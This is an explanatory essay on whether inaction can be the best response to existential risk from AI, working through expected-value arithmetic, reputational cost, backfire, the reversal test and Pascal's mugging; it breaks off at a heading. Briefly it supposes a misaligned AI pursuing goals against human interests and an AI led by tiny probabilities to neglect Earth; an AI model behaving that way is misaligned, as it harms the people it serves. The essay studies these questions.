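# Can doing nothing be the best choice when existential risk from AI is at stake?

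## What the question is and what doing nothing means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or some other permanent loss of most of the value that humanity's future could hold. Researchers, foundations, campaigners and governments have tried to lower this risk, for instance by studying how to make AI systems safe or by writing laws. They could instead have done nothing. With so much at stake, doing nothing looks unlikely to be the best option, since even an attempt that changes the odds slightly seems to gain or lose an enormous amount, depending on the direction of the change.

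In March 2025, a few comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, made this reasoning explicit. From 17 to 23 March, the forum's users debated whether the next person or dollar does more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which humanity survives (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) invited them to vote and give their reasons. John Salter wrote that the far future, on its present course, looks bad on average, so reducing extinction risk only multiplies a negative expected value. Greg Colbourn asked why Salter did not, in that case, work to increase the risk. "It would be odd if doing nothing was the best course of action", he added, when the stakes are so high either way. Salter answered that increasing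 the risk would be hard to do without breaking good rules of thumb, such as not lying and not killing people. Michael St Jules replied that people could do something milder without breaking such rules, by arguing in public that reducing extinction risk is harmful or of doubtful value and so persuading others to stop.

Colbourn's remark assumes that some actions raise the risk, others lower it, and doing nothing falls in between, so anyone who knows whether survival is good or bad should want to either raise or lower the risk. Salter did not dispute this, but he ruled out one direction on moral grounds, and St Jules reintroduced a gentler version of it. The answer therefore depends on which actions a person can actually take and what else those actions cause, as well as on the size of the stakes.

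The commenters were discussing extinction from any cause, but even "extinction" is hard to define when the cause is AI. Tremlett had defined "our" extinction as that of intelligent life originating on Earth. William Kiely objected that this definition would not count a case where an AI wiped out humanity and carried on by itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that most existential risk from AI does not lead to human extinction. The wider term, existential risk, covers both an AI that replaces humanity with something worthless and one that leaves people alive with almost no say over their future.

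### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A small-scale example comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. He wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that an empty cave is unsafe, in the sense relevant to a decision, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

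In an example with invented numbers, a hiker caught in the rain values a dry night in the cave at 10 and meeting the lion at −1,000, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that the lion is inside. Going in then has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −10.2. She values a wet night outside at −3, so she should stay out, even though the cave is almost certainly empty. Staying outside is the closest option to doing nothing, but it still has a negative value. If the rain turned into a blizzard and she valued a night outside at −15, she should go in.

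The lion is either there or not, so the 2% describes the hiker's evidence. Probabilities of existential catastrophe likewise express how confident a reasonable person should be, given what anyone now knows.

Let V stand for the stakes, the difference in value between humanity avoiding an existential catastrophe and suffering one. An attempt that lowers the probability of catastrophe by d adds d × V in expected value. If V is large enough, this product is huge even when d is tiny, so much of the argument depends on how large V is.

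### Where the large numbers come from

The best-known estimates come from Bostrom (2003). *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many lives could exist if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It assumes that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ at a time across the supercluster. Every century of delay in settling it therefore forgoes roughly 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate of 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, which implies more than 10¹³ lives lost per second of delay.

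Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though a figure like that seems to call for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reasoned that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers have mostly kept his point about risk. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains that people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing so badly, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

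By 2013 Bostrom had a version that needs no space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). His larger estimates are 10³⁴ life-years for biological humans across the reachable universe and 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² ordinary lives, for minds that run on computers.

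He then made the point with a still smaller reduction in risk, one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, while giving the figure of 10⁵² only a 1% chance of being right. He valued this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his own inputs give 10³⁰. The error understates his case, but it is a little unsettling that a mistake of ten orders of magnitude leaves the conclusion unchanged, because it means ordinary checking will not constrain such a calculation. David Thorstad, a philosopher, quotes the passage about 10¹⁶ lives at the head of a series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, in which he sets out to show how estimates of this kind have been inflated.

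Much smaller stakes follow if one counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom considered this too. On such a view sudden extinction would cost each of the then six billion people about 40 years of life, a disaster that he placed in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk becomes very important without overriding everything else. With today's population of about 8 billion the loss is 320 billion life-years. (Bostrom added that the figure could become astronomical again if some people now living had even a 1% chance of surviving into an age of space settlement and vastly extended lives.)

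| What one counts | Stakes in life-years | Value of cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living people, 40 more years each | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 3,200 life-years, or 80 people's remaining lives |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ life-years |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10²⁶ life-years |
| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴⁶ life-years |

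The last three rows rest on assumptions that Bostrom states: future lives are on the whole worth living, two such lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life counts the same whenever it takes place. Salter rejected the first of these. Anyone who agrees with him can accept the size of every number in the table but make it negative. Bostrom responds to doubts about what is valuable by arguing that humanity should preserve its ability to find out, which extinction would end. This has some force against someone who is unsure whether the future will be good, but less against someone who is confident that it will be bad.

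None of these figures identifies an action that would lower the risk. They put a price on a reduction once somebody has achieved it.

### Never trying, waiting, and working on something else

Inaction here means making no attempt to change existential risk from AI, either permanently or for now. Consider a donor with a million dollars who has just read Bostrom. She may decide that nothing she could fund would help and put the matter aside for good. She may invest the money and look again in five years, when she expects to know more or to find better projects. Or she may buy malaria nets. Each choice leaves existential risk from AI about where it was for the moment, so each could be called doing nothing about it.

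Her reasons would have little in common, though. She has to believe that no attempt, now or later, would do more good than harm if she is to put the matter aside permanently. That is a strong claim, because it covers projects nobody has thought of yet. Waiting makes sense only if later chances will be better than present ones and will not come too late. Buying the malaria nets is right if they do more good per dollar than AI safety research, even if she thinks that research works. Evidence for one of these decisions can be evidence against another. For example, evidence that good projects will appear in five years supports waiting over giving up permanently.

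Calling for AI developers to wait is different from doing nothing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to build AI that far surpasses human abilities, counting only the interests of people who already exist. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course under many of his assumptions is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. A company that pauses for safety is acting to change the risk, and so is a campaigner who presses it to pause. Talking people out of their work on extinction risk, as St Jules suggests, is also a form of action.

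Decision theorists treat inaction as one act among others, so its value isn't automatically zero but depends on what happens when nobody interferes. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) gives the example of a computer that works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. Its owner has no technical knowledge, and there is no repair shop nearby. Leaving the computer alone won't change how it runs, and tinkering will probably make it run worse, so she should leave it alone. She can reach this conclusion without assigning a precise probability to anything. Vassend uses the case in a dispute between two theories of rational choice, but his way of representing inaction is useful outside that dispute. The expected value of not interfering is the value the owner would expect from the computer if it kept running undisturbed, which is considerable for a computer that mostly works.

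His more formal example shows why intervening can do harm. A mechanism gives the desired result only when two of its parts are in the same position, and normally one part follows the other. Suppose they match 90% of the time, and the leading part is equally likely to be in either of two positions. If somebody forces the following part into a fixed position, it no longer follows the leading part, and the chance of a match drops to 50%, whichever position she picks. A person who understood the mechanism might do better than 90%, but someone who doesn't understand it should leave it alone.

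Much of the disagreement is about whether AI resembles Vassend's computer. In his example, the owner starts with a machine that mostly works. Many people who fear AI believe it will go badly if left to itself, so Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a rocket in mid-air fits their view better. The rocket can hover for a while by burning just enough fuel to hold its position. This feels safer than climbing, but the rocket crashes when the fuel runs out.

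If a future without catastrophe is worth V and catastrophe is worth zero, a 10% chance of catastrophe without any attempt to reduce it gives inaction an expected value of 0.9 × V. An attempt that lowers the chance to 9.9% is worth 0.901 × V before its costs. Analysts often subtract 0.9 × V from both values and write inaction as 0, which doesn't change the comparison. But the 10% depends on what companies and governments do in the meantime, and it may be quite different next year.

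### Reputation, other uses and backfire

An attempt to reduce the risk also has second-order effects, which come from other people's reactions or from later choices. One is reputational damage, the loss of credibility or goodwill that makes later efforts by the same people or cause less effective. For example, a group of scientists might announce that a certain AI model will cause a disaster within a year. If none happens, the officials who met them the first time might decline to meet them again, even when they have much better evidence about another model.

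Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money, time or attention. An engineer who spends three years on AI safety could perhaps have spent them on early detection of pandemics, and whatever that work would have achieved is her opportunity cost, even if her AI research succeeds. In Vassend's example, the owner's evening at the cinema counts as the same act as leaving the computer alone, because the owner doesn't touch the machine in either case. That is fine as long as only the computer is at stake, but what a person does instead matters a great deal once other things have value too.

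An attempt to reduce a risk backfires when it increases that risk instead. Bostrom warned that efforts to act ahead of a danger "can easily backfire" in imperfect institutions. Leaders can use speculative threats to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, and existential risk may rise on balance. For example, a campaigner might warn a government that powerful AI systems are close and will determine who rules the world, and the government might respond with a crash programme to build them first.

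Some of these effects become negligible when V is large, but others grow with it. The direct good that malaria nets do is a fixed amount, which is negligible next to 10¹⁶ lives. Backfire changes the probability of catastrophe itself, so V multiplies the harm just as it multiplies the benefit. The same holds for lost credibility if that credibility would later have helped to reduce the risk. Suppose a public warning lowers the chance of catastrophe by two in a million but uses up trust that would later have lowered it by three in a million. The warning then leaves the world worse off by one millionth of V.

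## When expected value favours doing nothing

A public warning that uses up more trust than it is worth is one case of a general comparison. As before, d is the amount by which an action lowers the chance of catastrophe, here leaving other people's reactions aside. Let r be the amount of later risk reduction that becomes impossible because the action damages the reputation of the people behind it. Both d and r are probabilities. Every cost that stays the same however large the stakes are goes into k, including the good that the same money would have done elsewhere. The action's gain over inaction is then

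(d − r)V − k.

Inaction here means not trying to change the risk in either direction and putting the money or time to its best other use. It is optimal only if no action a person could take has a positive gain.

For a first calculation, let V be 8 billion lives, counting only people now alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also counts only existing people, for readers who doubt that creating happy people is as good as making existing people happy.

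Suppose an action lowers the risk by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation if 8 billion people are at stake. If a health charity could have saved ten people with the same money, the net gain is 8,000 − 10 = 7,990 lives. Now suppose the action also damages its backers' credibility, so that later efforts reduce the risk by two in a million less than they otherwise would. That loses 16,000 lives in expectation, and the total becomes 8,000 − 16,000 − 10 = −8,010, a net loss of 8,010 lives.

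The ten lives hardly matter in either case. Larger stakes make k negligible, but r matters as much as before. A campaigner who thinks the stakes are too high to worry about credibility is therefore mistaken, at least if that credibility would have helped to lower the risk later.

Some reputational damage belongs in k because it doesn't grow with V. For example, if scientists wrongly predict an AI disaster, officials might also stop listening to their advice on vaccines, and people could die as a result. Any damage that belongs in r should be counted as an expected loss. A 10% chance that a prediction fails in public, times a resulting loss of 20 in a million, gives an r of two in a million. r can also be negative, because people who turn out to be right gain credibility.

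Doing nothing is best only if it is better than "every action that a person could take", and that condition is hard to meet. The person whose warning would lose 8,010 lives might also be able to give money quietly to a research group, which would put nobody's credibility at risk. Even if the donation lowers the risk by only one in ten million and loses ten lives, it saves a net 790 lives in expectation. She should withhold the warning, but donating would be better than doing nothing.

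### Backfire

Suppose an attempt lowers the risk by s if it works and raises it by s if it backfires, and the chance that it backfires is q. The expected reduction in risk is (1 − q)s − qs, or (1 − 2q)s, which replaces d in the formula.

A campaign with s = one in a million and q = 0.49 is barely more likely to help than to harm. Yet it lowers the risk by 0.02 in a million on average, which is worth 160 lives when V is 8 billion, or 150 after subtracting the same ten-life cost. At q = 0.51, the campaign loses 160 lives on average before costs, and a campaign with exactly the opposite effect would save 160. The possible help and harm cancel only when q is exactly one half.

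The harm from a backfire may be larger or smaller than the benefit from success. If a campaign would lower the risk by s when it succeeds and raise it by 3s when it backfires, and the probability of a backfire is q, the expected reduction in risk is (1 − 4q)s. The campaign then does more harm than good in expectation once q is above a quarter. A critic who argues that a project might backfire therefore also has to estimate how likely that is and how much damage it would do.

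### The reversal argument

If one action makes catastrophe more likely, an action with the opposite effect makes it less likely, so evidence against the first is evidence for the second. This is why Greg Colbourn, in the forum exchange, found it odd that doing nothing could be the best choice.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed a careful version of this argument about the genetic enhancement of human intelligence. Many people think that raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and most of them would presumably also say that lowering it would be bad. Holding both views commits them to thinking that the present level is a local optimum, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. Only a few points on a curve that covers a wide range of values are local optima. It would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them, so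 Bostrom and Ord ask those who reject both changes for an explanation.

Without an explanation, they suspect status quo bias, a mistaken preference for an option because it is already in place. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, where most people in each of two groups preferred the service they already had. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their less reliable service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

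The test only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord describe several ways to meet it. Some process may already have tuned the value, as natural selection has presumably tuned the ratio of heart size to body size. Change may cost too much even if the present state isn't optimal, which may be why the United States has not adopted the metric system. Or the possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains. They add that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Similarly, a chance of backfire counts against a campaign only when q or the size of the damage is large enough.

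It is hard to see what process could have set humanity's efforts against AI risk at the best level. Natural selection works through many trials and failures, and an extinct species does not get another trial. The downsides of acting are a more promising explanation of why doing nothing could be best.

The reversal argument is stronger for existential risk than for intelligence because expected value is linear in the probability of catastrophe. Each reduction of one in a million adds the same amount, so expected value cannot peak at an intermediate probability. If V is not zero, some change in the probability would be an improvement if nothing had to be given up to achieve it.

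The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a worked example in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). A donor can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew measures value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

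| Future | Value | Probability if she keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In his formulas, donating to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in a hundred thousand (he gives one in ten thousand in the prose), and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. In expectation, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion of these years and the Quiet End Foundation removes about a billion, so keeping the money ranks between them.

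Pettigrew notes that the same sum might have saved a hundred young children from a fatal illness, adding about 7,000 years of life. This value, k, is less than a hundred-thousandth of the gain. His model doesn't include reputation. If giving to the Happy Future Fund meant losing more than one in a hundred thousand in later risk reduction, keeping the money would be better.

He then questions whether the donor ought to maximise expected value. Risk-averse people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and here the worst outcome is the long miserable future, which extinction would prevent. A sufficiently risk-averse donor should therefore prefer the Quiet End Foundation to both other options, including keeping her money. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the moral assumptions behind it.

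### The range of inaction

Inaction can come out best when actions in both directions have costs. Suppose that a person can choose between an action and its opposite. The action lowers the risk by d, which may be negative, because an action meant to help may really do harm. The opposite changes the risk by the same amount in the other direction. Each of them uses up r of later risk reduction and k of other good. Their gains over inaction are:

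- action: (d − r)V − k
- opposite action: (−d − r)V − k

For positive V, both are zero or less exactly when the size of d, whatever its sign, is at most r + k/V. The estimates of d that satisfy this condition make up the range of inaction. Here is how far the range extends on either side of zero when k is ten lives:

| Stakes V, in lives | No reputational cost | Reputational cost of 2 in a million |
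|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a billion | 2.00125 in a million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 2.000000001 in a million |

If there is no reputational cost, the range shrinks towards a single point as V grows, so Colbourn's intuition is very nearly right. But a reputational cost keeps the range at least r wide on each side, however large V is.

Reputational harm makes a large difference when a campaign may backfire. Suppose again that s = one in a million, V = 8 billion and k = ten lives. Without reputational harm, inaction is best only when the chance of backfire lies between about 49.94% and 50.06%, and few people's estimates will happen to fall in so narrow a range. A reputational harm of one in ten million, a tenth of the campaign's possible effect, widens the range to between 45% and 55%. Many people who have thought about a contested policy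 would put its chance of backfiring in that range.

The two losses need not be equal. Arguing in public against work on AI safety would probably lose a speaker more goodwill than arguing for it. If the loss is five in a million for arguing against and two in a million for arguing for, and V is very large, doing nothing is best when d is between minus five in a million and plus two in a million.

All this assumes that opposite actions have opposite direct effects, which is sometimes false. In Vassend's example of the two matching parts, forcing one part into either position lowers the chance of a match by 40 percentage points. Someone who learned that the first position was harmful and switched to the second would gain nothing.

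The formula can still represent this case. If f is the action's net effect on the chance of a good outcome and g is the opposite action's, then r becomes the harm they share, −(f + g)/2, and d becomes half the difference between them, (f − g)/2. In Vassend's mechanism, f and g are both −40 percentage points, so r is 40 points, d is zero, and inaction is clearly best. Similarly, a campaign for strict AI rules might provoke developers to hurry before the rules arrive, and a campaign against the rules might also encourage them to hurry. If both campaigns raise the risk, the reversal argument fails for that pair of actions.

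Bostrom and Ord answer the objection from transition costs by arguing that these costs occur once, while the benefits are permanent. This reply works well against k but less well against r, the loss of credibility, because that credibility might have decided whether there was a permanent benefit at all.

Bostrom and Ord also have a thought experiment that helps to distinguish two defenders of inaction. Poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so they argue that the higher level of intelligence was better all along.

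AI risk might fall slightly by luck, perhaps because a reckless company went bankrupt. Someone who does nothing only because acting would take too many resources would welcome the news, since she prefers lower risk. Someone who believed the old level of risk was optimal would have to want it back and consider spending resources to restore it.

### Small actions, jumps and kinks

Sometimes a large action does harm where a smaller version would help. Suppose that each thousand dollars a donor spends on publicity lowers the risk by 3 in a billion, but that publicity also annoys people, and that spending x thousand dollars causes enough annoyance to raise the risk by 0.01x² in a billion. Spending $400,000 lowers the risk by 1,200 in a billion and raises it by 1,600, so it is worse than doing nothing. The best amount is $150,000, which lowers the risk by 450 in a billion and raises it by 225.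 Even $1,000 is better than nothing, since it causes very little annoyance.

The same reasoning holds whenever the gain changes smoothly with the size of the action. On a graph of the gain, inaction is at zero, helpful actions are to the right and opposite actions are to the left. If the curve slopes at zero, a small enough step in the uphill direction is an improvement. The curve could be level at zero and fall on both sides, but that is the coincidence Bostrom and Ord want explained. They note that their test is less conclusive for large changes, since a wide interval is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Opposing both a huge safety campaign and a huge campaign against safety is therefore quite reasonable, but opposing every small step in both directions is harder to defend.

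Two features of the costs can make doing nothing the best choice. The first is a kink, a sharp corner in the cost curve at zero. Money produces one because a dollar spent either supporting or opposing AI safety can't buy malaria nets. Reputation may produce one too. If every thousand dollars of publicity lowered the risk by 3 in a billion but annoyed people enough to raise it by 4 in a billion, the campaign would increase the risk at every scale. The opposite campaign would be worse, raising the risk by 7 in a billion per thousand dollars. A kink in money alone becomes too slight to matter when V is large enough, but a kink in reputation matters at any V because the harm is itself an increase in risk.

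The other feature is a jump, a harm that arrives in full as soon as a person does anything. Officials may see a scientist who signs one open letter as an activist, however mild the letter is. Suppose this loses 100 in a billion of later risk reduction, after which each thousand dollars' worth of her effort lowers the risk by 3 in a billion with no further harm. Her effort is then a net loss if it totals less than about $33,300 and a net gain if it totals more. A jump therefore rules out small actions but not large ones, and she might do best to stay silent or to commit herself properly, depending on how much she has to give.

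### Whether the future is good on balance

We have assumed so far that V is positive. If the future is bad on balance, as Salter believes, V is negative. Any action that would have raised expected value then lowers it, so a pessimist has reason to want the opposite action.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, gives the most detailed defence of a positive V among these sources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count the welfare of all sentient beings equally, whenever they live. They first modelled a future in which today's world, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals, spreads into space. The result was positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives more relative weight to vast numbers of small wild animals whose lives may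 be mostly suffering. This approach therefore does not settle whether V is positive or negative.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what powerful beings in the future will want. These beings may share the values that people today would hold after long reflection, hold the exact opposite of those values, or care about things that people today find neutral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think opposite values are very unlikely, because only a few of the many possible sets of preferences are exact opposites of ours. If they are right, more beings will try to create value than to create its opposite.

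The argument is weakest on harm that nobody intends. People built factory farms because they liked meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. Future beings might create huge numbers of digital minds to do useful work and not care how those minds feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that side effects could outweigh intended effects. They conclude that V is positive on most views that value welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They also conclude that V is negative for people who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

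In Pettigrew's model, the same disagreement is about two probabilities. He made the long happy future a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, and said he was granting this because human lives have improved in the past. If the two probabilities were swapped, giving to the Quiet End Foundation would have the highest expected value, giving to the Happy Future Fund would have the lowest, and keeping the money would still be in the middle.

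### Complete ignorance about the sign

A more thorough doubt is that nobody can know anything about whether life will be good in a million years. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, defends this as a serious possibility, citing the poor record of long-range forecasts. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic experts, for instance, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Estimates of the value of the future assume that people will have good lives for between a hundred million and ten billion years. *Axiological Cluelessness* argues that, without usable evidence, every utopia is matched by an equally plausible dystopia, so good and bad futures should each get a probability of 50% and the expected value of the long-term future is zero.

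Only the value of the lives of people now alive remains. The preprint applies this to published estimates for a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems, which would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. The original estimates put 10¹⁶ life-years at stake, and five of the six came to less than $100 per life-year saved, which is the cost at the best global health charities. With only 4 × 10¹¹ life-years at stake, one of the six comes to less than $100. By most of these estimates, the money would therefore do more good at the health charities.

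This can justify inaction on existential risk because of k. When the expected V is close to zero, k/V is large and so is the range of inaction. But this happens only under very narrow conditions. If the good and the bad future are equally large and the good one has probability p, the expected stakes are (2p − 1) times that size, as with backfire, and are zero only at p = 0.5. In the preprint's calculations, a 50.1% probability that the life-years saved would be mostly good is enough to make the programme better than the health charities on four of the six estimates.

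Expected value also does not favour doing nothing when two separate uncertainties are each close to 50/50. Suppose a future of 10¹⁶ lives has a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being equally bad, and the campaign with q = 0.49 tries to protect it. If the two uncertainties are independent, the campaign is still worth four million lives in expectation.

Bad forecasting supports 50% less strongly than the preprint needs. It is a reason to spread one's estimates widely, but they could still centre above or below zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely on a general claim that beings tend to pursue what they value, which doesn't require anyone to predict a particular century. The preprint replies that general principles about human behaviour may stop holding too. Perhaps they will, but anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that they will keep holding has a reason to move off 50%.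 Refusing to choose any exact figure is a different position, which has to be represented with sets of probabilities.

AI complicates the doubt further, because extinction caused by AI might not leave an empty universe. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in a reply quoted in the preprint, say that in the scenarios that worry them a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way, and work on AI safety aims to make it a better one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expect that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would settle space itself and might create many digital minds without caring about their welfare. They say settlement by beings with human values would be preferable on nearly all moral views.

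If human extinction would leave an indifferent AI running the universe, a pessimist should compare a human future with that outcome rather than with an empty universe. If a human future is worth −5 and an empty universe 0, extinction looks like an improvement. But if the alternative is a universe run by an indifferent AI, worth −20, then V is +15. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider the moral view most hostile to their conclusion, which combines an overriding concern with suffering, no expectation of ever changing one's mind, and values that most of humanity opposes. They find that, on this view, targeted work against extinction in general looks unexciting or neutral, but work against extinction by misaligned AI is probably still good. Much depends on whether such an AI would create minds that can suffer. If it filled the universe with machinery that felt nothing, the right comparison would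 again be with an empty universe.

### Which worlds get saved

Someone confident that the future is good on average may still be unsure whether the particular futures that an action saves are good. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* raised this possibility with the example of war. Perhaps humans can become permanently peaceful, or perhaps some violence will always remain. A war that ends humanity is much more likely in the second case. If a permanently violent future would be terrible, the danger of such a war makes that terrible future less likely.

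Suppose the world has an 80% chance of being peaceful, with a value of 10, and a 20% chance of being violent, with a value of −20. The expected value of the future is then 8 − 4 = 4, which is positive. An asteroid could strike either world, so deflecting it is worth 4. A final war happens only in the violent world, so preventing it is worth −20. V therefore depends on which catastrophe an action prevents and on what must be true of the world for the action to make a difference.

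One reader of the essay replied that a nuclear war could begin by accident, which would reveal little about human nature. Trammell accepted that preventing nuclear war might therefore not be very different from deflecting asteroids. Another reader doubted that one leader's decision to start a war would reveal much about how people behave in other circumstances or later centuries. A third thought that the long-run value of the world depends mostly on broad facts, such as the tendency of agents to seek what makes them happy.

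The readers' guesses about AI differ. One expected careful analysis to put more emphasis on AI and less on nuclear weapons, but also to count against safety methods that risk producing an "almost aligned" AI. Another observed that alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, makes the most difference when the problem is neither very easy nor very hard. In such a world, somebody would have built a misaligned AI without the research. The careless developers are presumably still there afterwards, so the world that survives may be worse than average, which would lower V. V would be negative only if the saved worlds were worse than what the AI would have done with the universe, which is a far stronger claim.

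### Surviving now and deciding later

Bostrom responds to such doubts by arguing that humanity should preserve its ability to find out what is valuable. This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Later generations could still decide not to spread into space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the option value argument only in part. The choice of whether to settle space is worth something only if the people who make it have good values, understand the consequences and can make everyone comply. A civilisation like that would probably have settled space decently anyway. In one version of their model, with the value of the future most likely between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale, option value was only 0.07.

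*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same objection. Beings in the worst futures will have neither the wish nor the power to end their civilisation, or those futures would not be so bad. But the paper concludes that some effort should go into improving the futures in which humanity survives, and it expressly rejects raising the risk of extinction. Lukas Gloor, whom it quotes at length, thinks option value still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. In any case, humanity can decide later only if it survives until then, which is a reason to act now.

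### From a bad future to inaction

Pessimism about the future does not by itself support inaction. Someone who is sure that V is negative can use the same formula if she measures progress in the direction she favours, uses the absolute value of V, and takes r to be the later influence that her own side would lose. When the stakes are large, she then has as strong a reason to raise the risk as an optimist has to lower it.

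She needs further premises to conclude that she should do nothing, and none of them follows from her view of the future. She might have no means of affecting the risk. She might find that every means would harm her side more than help it, which is plausible, because a group known for wanting extinction would struggle to get people to listen to it on anything else, including the prevention of suffering. Or she might accept moral limits on what she may do, as Salter did. To justify doing nothing, these premises must rule out mild actions, such as the public persuasion that St Jules suggested, as well as violent ones.

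Someone who is merely unsure about V needs different premises. Either her expected V must be so close to zero that k outweighs it, or her estimate of d must lie within r of zero. In the first case the formula favours the health charity, so she is inactive only on existential risk. In the second it favours holding back from the actions she has examined, but a quieter action with a smaller r might still be worth taking.

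Both of them also have to consider actions that don't change the probability of extinction. A pessimist might, for instance, be able to win legal protection for digital minds before anyone builds them in large numbers. If that made a miserable future slightly less miserable, it would do good by her own standards without raising any risk. Inaction is her best choice only if efforts like this would fail too.

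## Tiny probabilities and infinite values

In the calculations so far, changing the chance of catastrophe by one in a million has outweighed saving lives that a donor could save for certain. A person can accept every estimate in such a calculation and still refuse to let a tiny chance of an enormous good decide what she does. If her effort has only a tiny chance of mattering, she may decide not to try to change the risk.

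### Pascal's mugging

The standard example of such a chance comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels tall, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but anyone who maximises expected value has to multiply the chance that he isn't by the number of lives, and the product stays enormous even if that chance is a decimal point followed by millions of zeros and a 1.

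The difficulty comes from a common way of making Occam's razor precise, in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. Describing 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols, so including such a huge number makes the stranger's threat only a little less probable. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way would neglect the whole Earth for the sake of far-fetched threats, but he offered no solution.

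Bostrom (2009) used smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun instead promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Handing over the wallet therefore has an expected gain of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands it over.

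At first, Pascal thought the mugger was much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100. But when the talk turned to magic, and before he heard the offer, he agreed to assign the same probability to every promise, which may have been a mistake. If his confidence had fallen quickly enough as the promises grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post looked for other reasons to refuse. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely than paying. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which is enough to favor paying when the stakes are this large. A third said that if you pay once and others hear about it, anyone can control you by making up a big number. This indirect effect of paying is a good practical reason to refuse ordinary muggers, but the money lost to later muggers is a fixed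 amount, so a large enough threat still outweighs it.

### Whether work on AI risk is such a case

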